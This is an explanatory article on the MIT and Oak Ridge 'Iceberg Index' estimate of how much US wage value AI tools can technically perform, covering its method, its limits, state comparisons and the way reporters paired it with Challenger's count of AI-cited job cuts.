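# The MIT "Iceberg Index" study of how much US work AI can perform, and its use in reporting on layoffs

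## The study, the layoff count and the terms they use

The Iceberg Index is an estimate of how much paid work in the United States existing AI tools can technically do. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Oak Ridge National Laboratory (a US government research center) and several other bodies published it in October 2025. Their main estimate is that AI tools can perform skills that account for 11.7% of the value of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. The team also reports a narrower figure, the Surface Index, which applies the same measure only to computing and technology occupations, where most of the visible use of AI occurs. The Surface Index is 2.2%.

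In December 2025 news outlets began to report the study's 11.7% figure alongside a count of job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm, had found that US employers named AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 of the cuts they announced that year. Printing the two numbers together suggests that these cuts are the first effects of what the study measured. Whether that is right depends on how each number was produced and on a few ordinary words, such as "job", that researchers and reporters use in different senses.

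### Who produced the two figures

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) has ten authors, whose listed affiliations include the North Carolina General Assembly, which is that state's legislature, and Utah's Office of AI Policy. The lead author, Ayush Chopra, is a doctoral candidate at the MIT Media Lab. Prasanna Balaprakash, a director at Oak Ridge, co-leads the work. The group calls itself Project Iceberg and wants to show state governments where AI could change work before any change appears in unemployment statistics. Smith (2025), in *MIT report*, wrote for the magazine Fortune that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah had begun to use the platform by late November 2025. Officials from two of these first three users, North Carolina and Utah, helped to write the study.

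Oak Ridge awarded the project computing time, and MIT funding supported Chopra. The AI company Anthropic gave the project API credits for free use of its models through a programming interface. The team also checked part of the index against data that Anthropic publishes on how people use its model Claude.

The project received more support in 2026, too late to have affected the 11.7% estimate. The GitLab Foundation, a grant-maker, chose Project Iceberg from more than 800 applicants to its AI for Economic Opportunity Fund. According to MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg receives AI for Economic Opportunity grant from GitLab Foundation*, the team will receive $250,000, further API credits and six months of technical help from OpenAI engineers. OpenAI and two philanthropies, Ballmer Group and the Annie E. Casey Foundation, also support the group of grantees. The money is for extending the index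 to individual ZIP codes and updating it regularly. AI companies gain when employers believe that AI can do a lot of work, and two of them have helped the project. That alone is no reason to doubt the estimate, whose accuracy depends on its method.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers hire to help the people they dismiss find new work. It also publishes a monthly report on the job cuts that US employers announce, with annual totals going back to 1989. Since 2023 it has kept a separate count of cuts that employers attribute to AI. The firm's *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) lists 1,206,374 announced cuts for 2025, of which employers attributed 54,836, or about 4.5%, to AI.

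### Tasks, skills, occupations and jobs

Chopra and colleagues use the financial analyst to show what their index does and does not measure. The same example also helps to distinguish four words that people use interchangeably in everyday conversation.

A task is a piece of work, such as reading a company's quarterly accounts and pulling out the key figures. A skill is an ability that tasks draw on, such as critical thinking or programming, and an analyst uses both of these in many tasks. An occupation, such as "financial analyst", covers everyone who does broadly the same kind of work. A job is a single position with a single employer, such as one analyst's position at a bank. A person who is laid off loses a job in this sense. Occupations shrink or grow, usually slowly, and a machine can take over a skill without any job disappearing.

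O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department, is the standard American source on what occupations involve. Its compilers use expert assessments and surveys of workers. For each of the 923 occupations in the study, such as financial analyst, O*NET contains ratings of 35 skills, 33 areas of knowledge and 41 general work activities. One scale, from 1 to 5, measures each item's importance to the occupation, and another, from 0 to 7, measures the level required. O*NET also includes written descriptions of what workers do from day to day.

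Chopra and colleagues use the word "skill" more loosely than O*NET does. They count more than 32,000 distinct skills across the workforce, while O*NET's skills list has 35. They also define the index in one place by the skills that AI can perform and in another by the tasks. This looseness matters little for most purposes, but "skill" in this study is best read as "some identifiable part of the work" rather than as a talent that a person has.

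The last component is wage value, the pay that goes with a skill, an occupation or a region. In an invented example, a state has 1,000 financial analysts who earn $100,000 each, so the occupation's wage value there is $100 million. If AI tools can perform skills that account for 12% of that value, the exposed wage value is $12 million.

The exposure is spread across all 1,000 analysts, each of whom has some work that a tool could take on and much more that it could not. The index therefore does not show that AI can replace 120 of them, even though $12 million would pay that many. The team explains in a list of frequently asked questions, Project Iceberg's *The Iceberg Index*, that a score of 12% refers to 12% of an occupation's wage value, not 12% of its jobs. Likewise, the national figure is 11.7% of wage value, not 11.7% of workers, although several headlines, including CBS News' *AI can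 already do the work of 12% of America's workforce*, came close to presenting it as a share of workers.

In *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*, Chopra (2026) argues more broadly that jobs are bundles of skills and that AI automates some of those skills before others, so the work inside a job changes long before the job title does. This description seems right, but it does not rule out job losses. If AI took over an eighth of the weekly work of a bank's 100 analysts, the bank could share out the rest among 88 of them. It could also keep all 100 and have them follow more companies. The analysts cannot use an index of skills to predict which the bank will do.

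### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Technical exposure is the overlap between what AI tools can do and the skills an occupation uses. It doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the tools. Financial analysts, for example, are exposed because software can process documents and carry out routine analysis. Chopra and colleagues compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows the places at risk but doesn't predict when an earthquake will happen.

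Adoption is the next step, when an employer puts the tools to work. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, define it as the deployment of automation in real work activities and workflows, and they treat it as what determines how much of the technical potential an organization captures. A bank that changes its workflows so that software writes the first draft of every research report has adopted AI much more fully than one that only buys licenses for its analysts, and the consequences for staff are likely to differ.

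Displacement means that workers lose jobs, or do not get them, because AI does the work. For example, if a bank used to hire ten new analysts each year and now hires six because AI does the work junior analysts did, it has displaced four people it never employed. The bank has not laid anyone off, and it may not announce the change.

Whether exposure leads to displacement, then, depends on decisions by particular employers. Chopra and colleagues list some of the influences on those decisions: firms' strategies, how workers adapt, regulation, what society will accept and the state of the economy. They write that the index predicts neither job losses nor the pace of adoption. They also write that financial analysts "will not disappear", and that AI may reshape the role without necessarily reducing the number of people in it. The claim about analysts is reasonable, but it is the authors' opinion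 and not a result, because an index that leaves out employers' decisions cannot show whether analysts will keep their jobs.

The project's publicity is sometimes less restrained. The MIT Media Lab, announcing the GitLab grant, described the index as "an early warning signal of AI-driven labor market risk". Exposure is a useful warning only if job losses tend to follow it, and the index does not show whether they do.

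Challenger counts job cuts that employers announce, meaning public statements that they plan to eliminate positions. These plans may take years to carry out. In November 2026, for example, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, mentions this plan under that month's cuts in consumer products. Some of the counted positions are eliminated when employees accept early retirement or another offer to leave, so even a completed cut may not be a layoff in the usual sense.

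An AI-cited job cut is an announced cut that Challenger files under "Artificial Intelligence" because the employer gave AI as the reason. If a bank said it would eliminate 200 positions because of AI, Challenger would count all 200 in that category. The bank might already have software that does the work, or expect to have it next year, or it might have lost money and prefer to blame AI. Critics use the term "AI washing" for blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. Challenger's published tables sort cuts by industry, state and reason but not by occupation, so they wouldn't show how many of the 200 were financial analysts. The index starts from occupations, so there is no simple way to check it against Challenger's counts.

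### From October 2025 to January 2026

The order of events has become unclear, partly because news outlets covered the study some weeks after it came out. Quartz reports that the index was first unveiled in August 2025. Chopra and colleagues dated the full report on their project website October 16, 2025, and posted the paper that same month on arXiv, a public server for research papers.

The report and the text now on arXiv give the same headline figures but differ in some of their wording. The report's subtitle has "workforce exposure" where the arXiv version has "skills-centered exposure", and a sentence about headlines on tech layoffs in the report is about headlines on tech skills on arXiv. Such changes suit a measure of skills. But both versions introduce the Surface Index in a passage that says more than 100,000 job losses in 2025 "were linked to AI restructuring", and they give no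 source there. The study therefore put a layoff figure next to its own index before any journalist did.

The paper had been public since October, but wide coverage began on Wednesday, November 26, when the business channel CNBC reported it as a new release. PYMNTS's *MIT Says AI Could Replace Nearly 12% of US Workforce* followed CNBC's account. So did Smith, who wrote in Fortune a day later that MIT had written the research in October but released it that Wednesday. Later articles repeat this small error, describing the study as "released" in November.

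Within weeks, the MIT study was being cited alongside a count of layoffs. By the end of November, Challenger had recorded 54,694 announced job cuts that year for which employers cited AI. The Office of Rep. Foushee (2025) used that number in a congressional report in December, where it described the announced cuts as "jobs lost". Communicate Online's *AI was directly behind 55,000 layoffs in 2025* gave the count as "nearly 55,000", then cited the MIT study as evidence of what AI can already do.

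Challenger published its year-end report on January 8, 2026. December had added only 142 AI-cited cuts, bringing the 2025 total to 54,836. A second round of articles followed. Fortune (2026) reported the new total on January 22, and Digital Journal's *AI and automation cut 54,836 U.S. jobs in 2025* again paired it with the MIT study. Chopra's essay on skills and jobs, dated January 12, also appeared during this period.

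The layoff count has changed considerably since then. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, uses Challenger's figures to report that employers attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced. The 11.7% figure is still an estimate about the AI tools of 2025.

Readers could draw opposite conclusions from the two figures. One might treat 11.7% of wage value as if it were 11.7% of the study's 151 million workers, or nearly 18 million people, and see the 55,000 cuts as the start of much larger losses. Another might argue from the same figures that AI can do a great deal of work but has eliminated very few jobs. Both arguments assume that the figures measure an earlier and a later stage of one process. The question is whether they do, and what, if anything, follows from comparing them.

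## How the Iceberg Index is calculated

The 11.7% figure is a weighted average. Chopra and colleagues estimated how much of each occupation's work AI tools could do, then weighted the occupations by employment and pay to produce state and national figures. They took job data mainly from government sources and information about AI tools from online software listings. They used a language model to match each tool with the skills it could perform. Those matches probably affect the result more than any other part of the calculation, and they are also the hardest part for an outsider to check.

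### Skills in each occupation

The calculation starts from O*NET's importance and level ratings. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* explains the difference with the example of speaking, which is important to both lawyers and paralegals but which lawyers need at a higher level. On a 0-to-100 version of the level scale, lawyers score 70 and paralegals 54. For comparison, greeting tourists and explaining the local attractions is a 28, and arguing a case before the Supreme Court is an 85.

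O*NET converts its original ratings to a 0–100 scale by subtracting the lowest possible rating, dividing by the range and multiplying by 100, so an importance of 3 on the scale from 1 to 5 becomes 50. The conversion affects any weighted average, because a skill that workers rate "not important" has a weight of 1 on the original scale and 0 on the converted one. Chopra and colleagues do not specify which scale they used.

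The origin of the study's 32,000 skills is a bigger puzzle. The study cites O*NET and the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau, as its sources, but O*NET rates only 109 items for each occupation. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), who reviewed this and other measures for the O*NET program in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, found that neither source has a list of skills that detailed and could not tell where the 32,000 came from. They are well placed to know what O*NET contains, since Lewis works at the center that develops it. O*NET's task descriptions would not be enough either, since *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts only 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in a recent version.

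The length of the skills list affects how much one tool can cover. A program that reads text aloud might make all speaking count as something AI can do if the list treats speaking as a single skill, but it might cover only three skills if the list divides speaking into fifty narrower ones.

### The catalog of AI tools

The team's catalog has more than 13,000 tools from three sources. The first is implementations of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to other software. A typical implementation is a small program that lets a model search a company's database or add a meeting to a calendar. Chopra and colleagues describe this group as software development tools, although the standard has many other uses.

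The second source is Zapier, a commercial service that links office applications. A customer can use it to copy each new entry in an online form into a spreadsheet and email a colleague about it. The third is OpenTools, an online directory of AI applications, from which the team took more specialized products.

Chopra and colleagues used existing products rather than tests of what the newest models can do. They reason that a model can do well on a test and still have no effect on work until somebody builds it into a usable product and employers adopt it. They therefore call their estimate of immediate exposure conservative. That is fair in this respect, but they also describe the catalog as systems "deployed in enterprise contexts", and a listing is weak evidence of deployment. It shows that someone has built or advertised a tool, which may have no business customers or may not work very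 well.

Many of the 13,000 listed tools probably do similar things, and once one tool covers a skill, another adds nothing to that skill's exposure. A catalog half the size could therefore produce nearly the same index if it covered the same skills.

### Matching tools to skills

To work out which skills each tool covers, the team used in-context learning, which means putting worked examples into a language model's prompt without retraining the model. The examples came from 600 occupations whose tasks people had already labeled with the skills they require. The team reserved another 300 occupations for validation, to check the model's answers against labels it had not seen. (The remaining 23 of the 923 occupations do not appear in either group.)

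The model then used each tool's description and other listing information to predict which skills the tool could perform. For example, it might link a program that extracts totals from invoices to processing information and some parts of accounting. People reviewed the predictions for consistency, corrected systematic errors and settled uncertain cases. The results form a large table, which the authors call a capability matrix, that records which skills each tool covers.

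This is a sensible way to sort 13,000 products, which would take people a very long time by hand. But the paper does not name the language model, give its accuracy on the 300 reserved occupations or state how many of its predictions people checked. Even high accuracy on those occupations would be only indirect evidence that the model labeled tools correctly, because the labeled examples connect tasks with skills, and the model then had to connect tools with skills. A model could correctly label bookkeeping as requiring attention to detail and still credit a tool with that skill because of an exaggerated product description. The procedure, as the paper describes it, did not require anyone to run a tool and check its output.

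### The formula and a worked example

Chopra and colleagues give the formula for an occupation's score only in words. They weight each skill by its "relative importance, automatability score, and prevalence", and the result lies between 0 and 100%. The following is a reconstruction of what they probably did, not a formula from the study:

Exposure = sum of (importance × prevalence × automatability) ÷ sum of (importance × prevalence)

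Both sums run over all the skills in the occupation. Automatability is 1 if AI tools can perform the skill and 0 if they cannot, though the word "score" may mean the team also allowed values in between. Dividing by the second sum keeps the result between 0 and 100%.

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) describes an older index with this structure. It adds up the links between ten AI applications and each of 52 human abilities, then weights each ability by its prevalence and importance in the occupation. The symbol for prevalence in the formula is L, which probably stands for O*NET's level rating. Chopra and colleagues may also mean level by "prevalence", because O*NET rates skills for importance and level but not for how often workers use them.

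The table applies the reconstructed formula to an invented occupation, the insurance claims clerk, with only four skills. The weight is importance multiplied by prevalence, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Skill | Importance | Prevalence | Weight | Automatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and checking data | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Talking with claimants | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Judging disputed claims | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
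| Scheduling inspections | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |

The four weights add up to 1.60. The two skills that tools can perform account for 0.40 of this, so the clerk's exposure is 0.40 ÷ 1.60, or 25%. If a region has 2,000 clerks who earn $50,000 each, their wage value is $100 million and the exposed part is $25 million.

The calculation assigns a dollar value to each skill. Scheduling has a sixteenth of the total weight, so it accounts for $6.25 million of the clerks' pay. No insurer pays its clerks separately for scheduling, and O*NET doesn't record pay by skill. The "wage value of skills" is therefore an occupation's ordinary pay, divided up on the assumption that more important skills account for more of it. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by wages hides differences within an occupation, where AI might do some tasks easily and others not at all.

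The published description leaves open details that can change the score considerably. With importance on O*NET's original scale from 1 to 5, the clerk's score rises from 25% to 28%. Without prevalence, it rises to 36%. The clerk is an invented example, and some of the differences might cancel out over hundreds of real occupations, but nobody can check this from the description.

### From occupations to regions

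To combine occupations, the team used employment counts and median wages from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, which covers about 134 million wage and salary workers. The American Community Survey provided the county, industry, age and education of 151 million workers. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, which may account for much of the difference between the two totals.

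Suppose the region with the claims clerks also has 5,000 home care aides who earn $40,000 each. Their wage value is $200 million. If their exposure is 4%, because little of their work happens on a computer, $8 million of that is exposed. The region then has $33 million of exposed wages out of $300 million, so its index is 11%.

Weighting by pay gives better-paid workers more influence on the index. This region's index would be 10% if each worker counted equally, and 14.5% if each of the two occupations counted equally. All three averages are valid, but they measure different things. MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg* describes the index as skill overlap "weighted by wage value", which corresponds to the 11% figure.

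The study's national totals do not quite fit this method. The study values the labor market at "over $9.4 trillion", and 11.7% of $9.4 trillion is $1.1 trillion, not the reported $1.2 trillion. The gap could come from rounding and a somewhat larger total, or the national percentage might be an average of the states' percentages.

The Surface Index is harder to explain. Chopra and colleagues equate it with $211 billion of wage value across 1.9 million technology workers, or about $111,000 per worker. That is roughly a full salary in the field, but the formula should count only the part of each salary tied to exposed skills. The project's earlier figures for North Carolina are similar. *The Invisible Economy* (Chopra, 2025) reported potential automation pressure on $12.8 billion of activity and 116,000 workers in the state, or about $110,000 each.

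The formula might have given technology occupations scores close to 100%, the team might have converted exposed wages into an equivalent number of full-time workers, or it might have added up the entire pay of a selected group of occupations. The study's conclusion, which refers to "technology occupations representing 2.2% of labor market wage value", seems to support the last explanation. If so, the Surface Index and the 11.7% figure measure different things, and the claim that one is five times the other is not a like-for-like comparison. The published description of the method is too brief to show which explanation is correct.

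### One tool is enough

The study's most consequential choice is to count a skill as automatable if "tools exist that language models can use to perform relevant tasks". Chopra and colleagues describe the resulting index as maximum technical exposure, because a skill counts even if AI has shown the capability in only one context.

In the claims clerk example, suppose a start-up lists a voice assistant that can phone claimants and ask about their accidents. Under this rule, talking with claimants would now count as automatable, and the clerk's exposure would rise from 25% to 62.5%, even if no insurer had bought the assistant and no one had measured how well it handles distressed callers. Real occupations have many more than four skills, so one listing would usually change a score much less, but the whole index is built from decisions of this kind.

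The rule ignores the quality of a tool's output, its reliability and its cost. A program that misreads one invoice in ten counts as much as one that misreads one in ten thousand, although an insurer could hand the work over only to the second. A tool that costs more to run than a clerk's salary also counts. Chopra and colleagues suggest adding results from tests of models' work to later versions, and they confirm in their FAQ that the index does not model economic incentives.

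O*NET's level ratings could have helped the index account for quality, but they may do the opposite. If "prevalence" does mean level, the index gives speaking more weight for lawyers than for paralegals, because lawyers need to be better at it. A tool that speaks only as well as a paralegal would count for both occupations and add more to the lawyers' score, even though one would normally expect a more demanding version of a skill to be harder to automate.

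Other researchers have used stricter rules. Mouchel and colleagues ask whether a current AI system could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. They use language models to rate the tasks, and require them to split each task into two to five parts and base their answer on the part that takes up most of the time. This prevents a tool that speeds up only a small part of a task from making the whole task count as exposed.

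Mouchel and colleagues give half credit to tasks that would need extra software or access to a company's internal systems. They found that the size of this credit determines whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than an influential earlier one, and they argue that no data can show what the right credit is. Chopra and colleagues had to make a similar decision, and their rule seems to count an existing tool in full, even if an insurer would need months to connect it to its records.

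The rule can also lead to an underestimate. A language model can draft a letter to a claimant without any additional tool, but the index includes that ability only if something in the catalog covers it. The catalog also dates from 2025, and AI tools have improved a great deal since. The main problem is that a rule based on whether tools exist cannot show how far off the estimate is, or in which direction.

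### Adoption and robots

In the main text of the study, the index has three components: the skills an occupation requires, how automatable those skills are, and the value of the work in wages and employment. An appendix adds a fourth, the "likelihood of adoption across industries". The authors write that they have data for every component, but they describe data for only the first three.

Adoption probably does not enter the calculation. Chopra and colleagues write elsewhere, and in their answers to frequently asked questions, that the baseline index makes no assumptions about adoption. The four components most likely describe the wider project, which includes a simulation in which adoption plays a part. If adoption did enter the calculation, the 11.7% would be a forecast of use instead of a measure of what AI can do. For example, a 40% likelihood of adoption in the insurance industry might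 reduce the claims clerk's score from 25% to 10%.

Robots are also missing from the index. The team left them out because data on their adoption are still immature. It refers readers to an appendix for more detail, but the appendix covers only simulation software and computing hardware. Confusingly, the project overview mentions tools with "physical capabilities". The index includes a warehouse worker's pay in the total, but a robot that lifts boxes adds nothing to the exposed share. A low score for a manual occupation therefore means that software can do little of the work, though other machines may be able to do much more of it.

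### The simulation of 151 million workers

The 11.7% comes from the table arithmetic described above, not from a simulation. Readers could easily think otherwise, because the study's abstract opens by describing 151 million workers as "autonomous agents" that interact with thousands of AI tools. The main text adds that the work runs on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge and one of the fastest in the world.

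The simulation uses what Chopra calls a Large Population Model. This is a type of agent-based model, a computer program in which many simulated individuals make decisions and affect one another. Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, distinguishes these "agents" from AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The simulated individuals stand for real people, and a Large Population Model has millions of them. The program moves forward in steps, and at each step it updates every individual according to a rule of this form:

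New state = f(current state, influences from contacts, own decision, environment)

In Chopra's main example, the individuals are 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. A resident's state includes whether they are infected and whether they are employed. Contacts at home or at work can pass on the virus, and residents may decide to stay home. The environment includes the disease and the labor market. Chopra uses the model to study how government stimulus checks can change people's behavior and the spread of the virus.

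A language model can supply the decisions, but asking it about 8.4 million people at every step would be impractical. Chopra instead groups people into "archetypes", such as everyone of a similar age and income. The program asks the language model several times what a person in each archetype would do, turns the answers into probabilities and uses them to draw a decision for each individual. With 100 archetypes, two decisions and ten repetitions, the program needs 2,000 queries per step instead of millions. Chopra reports that the New York simulation takes five minutes, compared with 50 hours for a conventional model.

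*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, supports the archetype shortcut for decisions in which everyone responds to the same information, such as whether to isolate. But infection depends on local contacts, and a simplified model that ignores them overestimates the peak of an epidemic. Looking for work is also partly local, so a simulation of the workforce would have to represent local job markets carefully.

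*Position* (2026), a paper about predicting AI's effects on labor, is more cautious. It warns that simulated people may reflect the language model's biases instead of the population's behavior, and that results are likely to change with the wording of the prompts. It recommends using such simulations alongside existing methods, mainly to generate and test hypotheses. This seems about right, because it is still unclear how employers will respond to AI.

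The index gives every claims clerk the same score, so the calculation requires only the number of clerks and their pay, not a simulated person for each one. It has no time steps and does not model people's decisions or their influence on each other. Scoring all 923 occupations on all 32,000 skills would take a table of fewer than 30 million entries, which an ordinary laptop could process in seconds.

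Before the study came out, Chopra wrote in *The Invisible Economy* that Large Population Models could already simulate people using census data, but that no equivalent census of AI agents existed. Project Iceberg would first catalog what AI agents can do in terms of human skills and then simulate people and AI together. The index is the result of the cataloging and an input to the simulation. Chopra and colleagues write that the study establishes the baseline index and that simulation results "will be presented in future work".

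Later descriptions have blurred this distinction. Putka and colleagues write that Large Population Models simulated whether AI could perform each skill, although the study's appendix attributes that step to a language model with examples in its prompt. MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the index "measures how exposure patterns compound across workers, firms, and regions". The index is a weighted average, so it cannot show that kind of compounding, though a simulation might.

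As of early December 2026, the project does not appear to have published the promised results. The Media Lab's February article describes a national model with more than 150 million simulated workers, but its only estimates are the same 2.2% and 11.7%. Later in the year, the Media Lab announced the GitLab grant and said it would support new simulation tools, among other things. Without the promised results, the project has no published estimate of how many employers will adopt AI tools or how many workers will lose their jobs as a result.

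## What the index found and how states used it

Chopra and colleagues found much more exposure to AI in ordinary office work than in technology jobs in every state. They therefore argue that state governments should prepare for AI even where there are few programmers. The figures broadly support this, but the differences between states are small and some of the published numbers conflict.

### The national figures

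The Surface Index is 2.2%, or about $211 billion, and covers 1.9 million workers by the team's count, including software engineers, data scientists and program managers. The Iceberg Index is 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion, and comes mostly from administrative, financial and professional work. An insurer's programmers can count toward both indexes, while its claims processors count only toward the Iceberg Index.

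This assumes that the larger figure includes the smaller one, which is not clear from the study. A drawing of an iceberg shows 2.2% above the water and 11.7% below, as if they were separate amounts that add up to 13.9%. But technology is one of two sectors that dominate Virginia's Iceberg score, which suggests that the index includes technology workers. If the 11.7% includes the 2.2%, the part outside technology is 9.5%, a little over four times the Surface Index, but the authors write that the hidden part is five times larger.

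The study's introduction also says that AI systems can technically perform about 16% of "classified labor tasks". This is a share of tasks, while the 11.7% is a share of wage value. Both figures could be right, because the share of wage value will be lower if the tasks AI can perform belong mainly to small or badly paid occupations. The study cites an appendix for the 16%, but the appendix doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, so it deserves less weight than the 11.7%.

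The $1.2 trillion is about $100 billion more than 11.7% of the study's $9.4 trillion labor market, a gap almost half the size of the Surface Index. Rounding could explain the gap only if total pay were about $9.8 trillion, which is an unlikely reading of "over $9.4 trillion". The 11.7% may instead be a simple average of the states' scores, which would give Wyoming as much weight as California. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall picture, but the $1.2 trillion is best treated as a rough figure.

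The figure of 1.9 million technology workers also looks too low to be a headcount. Chopra and colleagues write that the technology sector employs around 6% of the workforce, which would be about 9 million people, although that includes some salespeople and accountants.

### How the states compare

The table shows the scores that Chopra and colleagues give in their text. They present the other states' results on maps.

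| Place | Surface Index | Iceberg Index |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.2% | 11.7% |
| Washington | 4.2% | |
| Virginia | 3.6% | 12.48% |
| California | 3.0% | |
| Tennessee | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| Guam | 0.2% | |
| Iowa | | 12.22% |
| Ohio | | 11.8% or 11.34% |

Washington, Virginia and California have the highest scores on the Surface Index, as expected given where technology companies employ people. Eighteen states and territories are above the national average, and 36 are below it. Washington's score is about twenty times Guam's.

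States rank differently on the Iceberg Index. South Dakota, North Carolina and Utah score higher than California and Virginia, so all three must be above Virginia's 12.48%. Delaware also scores higher than California. The authors attribute Delaware's and Utah's high scores to their concentration of finance and administrative work, whereas California's workforce is more varied.

These differences are much smaller than those on the Surface Index. The four states with exact Iceberg scores all fall between 11.3% and 12.5%. This is not surprising, because every state has hospitals, schools and payroll departments, and the index gives an accountant the same score everywhere. State scores can differ only because of the mix of occupations and what those occupations pay. A state that scores one percentage point higher than another has one more exposed dollar in every hundred dollars of wages.

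The scores are so close together that small errors can change a state's rank. Both versions of the study give Ohio's score as 11.8% in a passage about industrial states and 11.34% in a later passage about the mix of industries. The higher figure puts Ohio above Tennessee and the national average, while the lower one puts it below both.

The authors put more emphasis on "automation surprise", their term for the gap between a state's two scores. Tennessee's Iceberg score of 11.6% is about nine times its Surface score of 1.3%. They attribute this to administrative and coordination work in factories and supply chains, and they find a similar pattern in Ohio and Michigan. They worry that such states may be preparing for robots on the factory floor and overlooking software in the office.

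The gap between a state's Iceberg and Surface scores reveals little about office work in industrial firms, such as purchasing at a car plant, which a state workforce agency could easily overlook. Iceberg scores are similar in all the states with published figures, so the gap depends mostly on how few technology workers a state has. Virginia's Iceberg score is only three and a half times its Surface score, mainly because Virginia has so many technology workers. The index also leaves out robots, so it can't show whether Tennessee's offices are more exposed than its factory floors.

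### Concentrated and spread-out exposure

Two states with the same score can have very different industries behind it. To measure this, Chopra and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which economists developed to study whether a few companies dominate a market. The team applies it to the industries in which a state's exposed wages arise:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

Here s₁ is the first industry's share of the state's exposed wages, s₂ is the second's, and so on for all N industries. Squaring the shares gives large industries extra weight. A state with all its exposure in one industry would score 10,000, and one with tiny amounts in very many industries would score close to zero.

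Suppose two states each have $10 billion of exposed wages in four industries. In the first state, each industry accounts for 25% of those wages, so the HHI is 10,000 × (4 × 0.25²), or 2,500. In the second, finance accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, so the HHI is 10,000 × (0.70² + 3 × 0.10²), or 5,200.

The actual scores run from 1,422 to 1,895. Iowa, at 1,463, has one of the most spread-out profiles in the country, and Delaware, where finance is important, scores 1,741. The Iceberg Index mainly contrasts Iowa with Virginia, which has almost the same Iceberg score. Iowa's exposure is spread over many industries, while finance and technology dominate Virginia's. The paper concludes that Virginia can concentrate on those two sectors, but a state like Iowa needs to coordinate across many.

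That advice is sensible, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equally sized industries that would produce the same score, which is nearly seven for Iowa and a little over five for the most concentrated state. Since no state scores above 1,895, finance and technology together can account for at most about 62% of Virginia's exposure, and the true share is probably lower. A plan for those two industries alone would therefore miss well over a third of the state's exposed wages.

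The team ranked the states by HHI and labeled the top third "most concentrated", so a third of them would get that label however evenly exposure was spread. Delaware is only three points above the cutoff for that group. The scores also depend on how finely the team divided the industries, which the study does not explain. Splitting finance into banking and insurance, for example, would make Delaware look less concentrated without changing anyone's work.

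A list of the most exposed industries would probably be more useful to a state official than the HHI. A state with 30% of its exposure in finance can have the same HHI as a state with 30% in health care, but the two would need very different training programs.

### GDP, income and unemployment

Chopra and colleagues also tested whether familiar economic statistics could substitute for their index. They ranked the 50 states by gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of a state's output), income per person and unemployment in the second quarter of 2025, then compared each ranking with the states' ranks on the two indexes. The table shows R², the share of the variation in one ranking that a straight-line relationship with the other explains.

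| Statistic | R² with Surface Index | R² with Iceberg Index |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Income per person | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The team tested the three statistics one at a time, and each explains less than 5% of the variation in the Iceberg Index. The study's abstract could be read as applying that figure to all three combined, but together they might explain more.

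The result shows that an official can't work out a state's Iceberg rank from its GDP, income or unemployment. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that the index is correct, because the three statistics would also explain almost none of the variation in random scores. The low R² also doesn't show that the index will predict job losses, because the test doesn't include data on later job losses.

There was little reason to expect the Iceberg Index to track GDP or unemployment closely. Total GDP mostly reflects a state's size, while the index is a percentage. Unemployment depends on how the economy is doing as well as on the kind of work people do. Ranking states also hides how close their Iceberg scores are, since a difference of a tenth of a point could move a state several places.

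A better comparison would be with occupation statistics, which already show how much of each state's total pay goes to office and administrative workers. If that share put the states in nearly the same order as the Iceberg Index, the catalog of 13,000 AI tools would add little to a comparison of states. Chopra and colleagues do not report such a test.

### What state governments did

According to Smith, the first three states on the project's platform were using it to inform their plans for AI and the workforce. Tennessee's plan is the clearest example. The state released it on November 24, 2025, two days before the wave of news coverage about the index began. The plan, which press reports called an AI Workforce Action Plan, covers more than the workforce. *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (State of Tennessee, 2025) describes it as the first action plan from the state's Artificial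 Intelligence Advisory Council, with proposals for using AI in government, education and industry.

MIT Media Lab later wrote that Tennessee had "formally adopted" the index in this plan as its framework for monitoring AI's effects on workers. This is probably an overstatement, because the plan is a recommendation that the council submitted to the governor and the leaders of the legislature, not a decision by the state. The index's inclusion in the plan also does not show that any agency has changed a training program or a budget because of it.

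The council that wrote the plan also included one of the study's authors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Balaprakash chosen for Tennessee's new AI advisory council* announced that Prasanna Balaprakash, who co-leads the work on the index, had joined the council, whose members the governor appoints. An AI specialist from a national laboratory in Tennessee is a natural choice for such a council.

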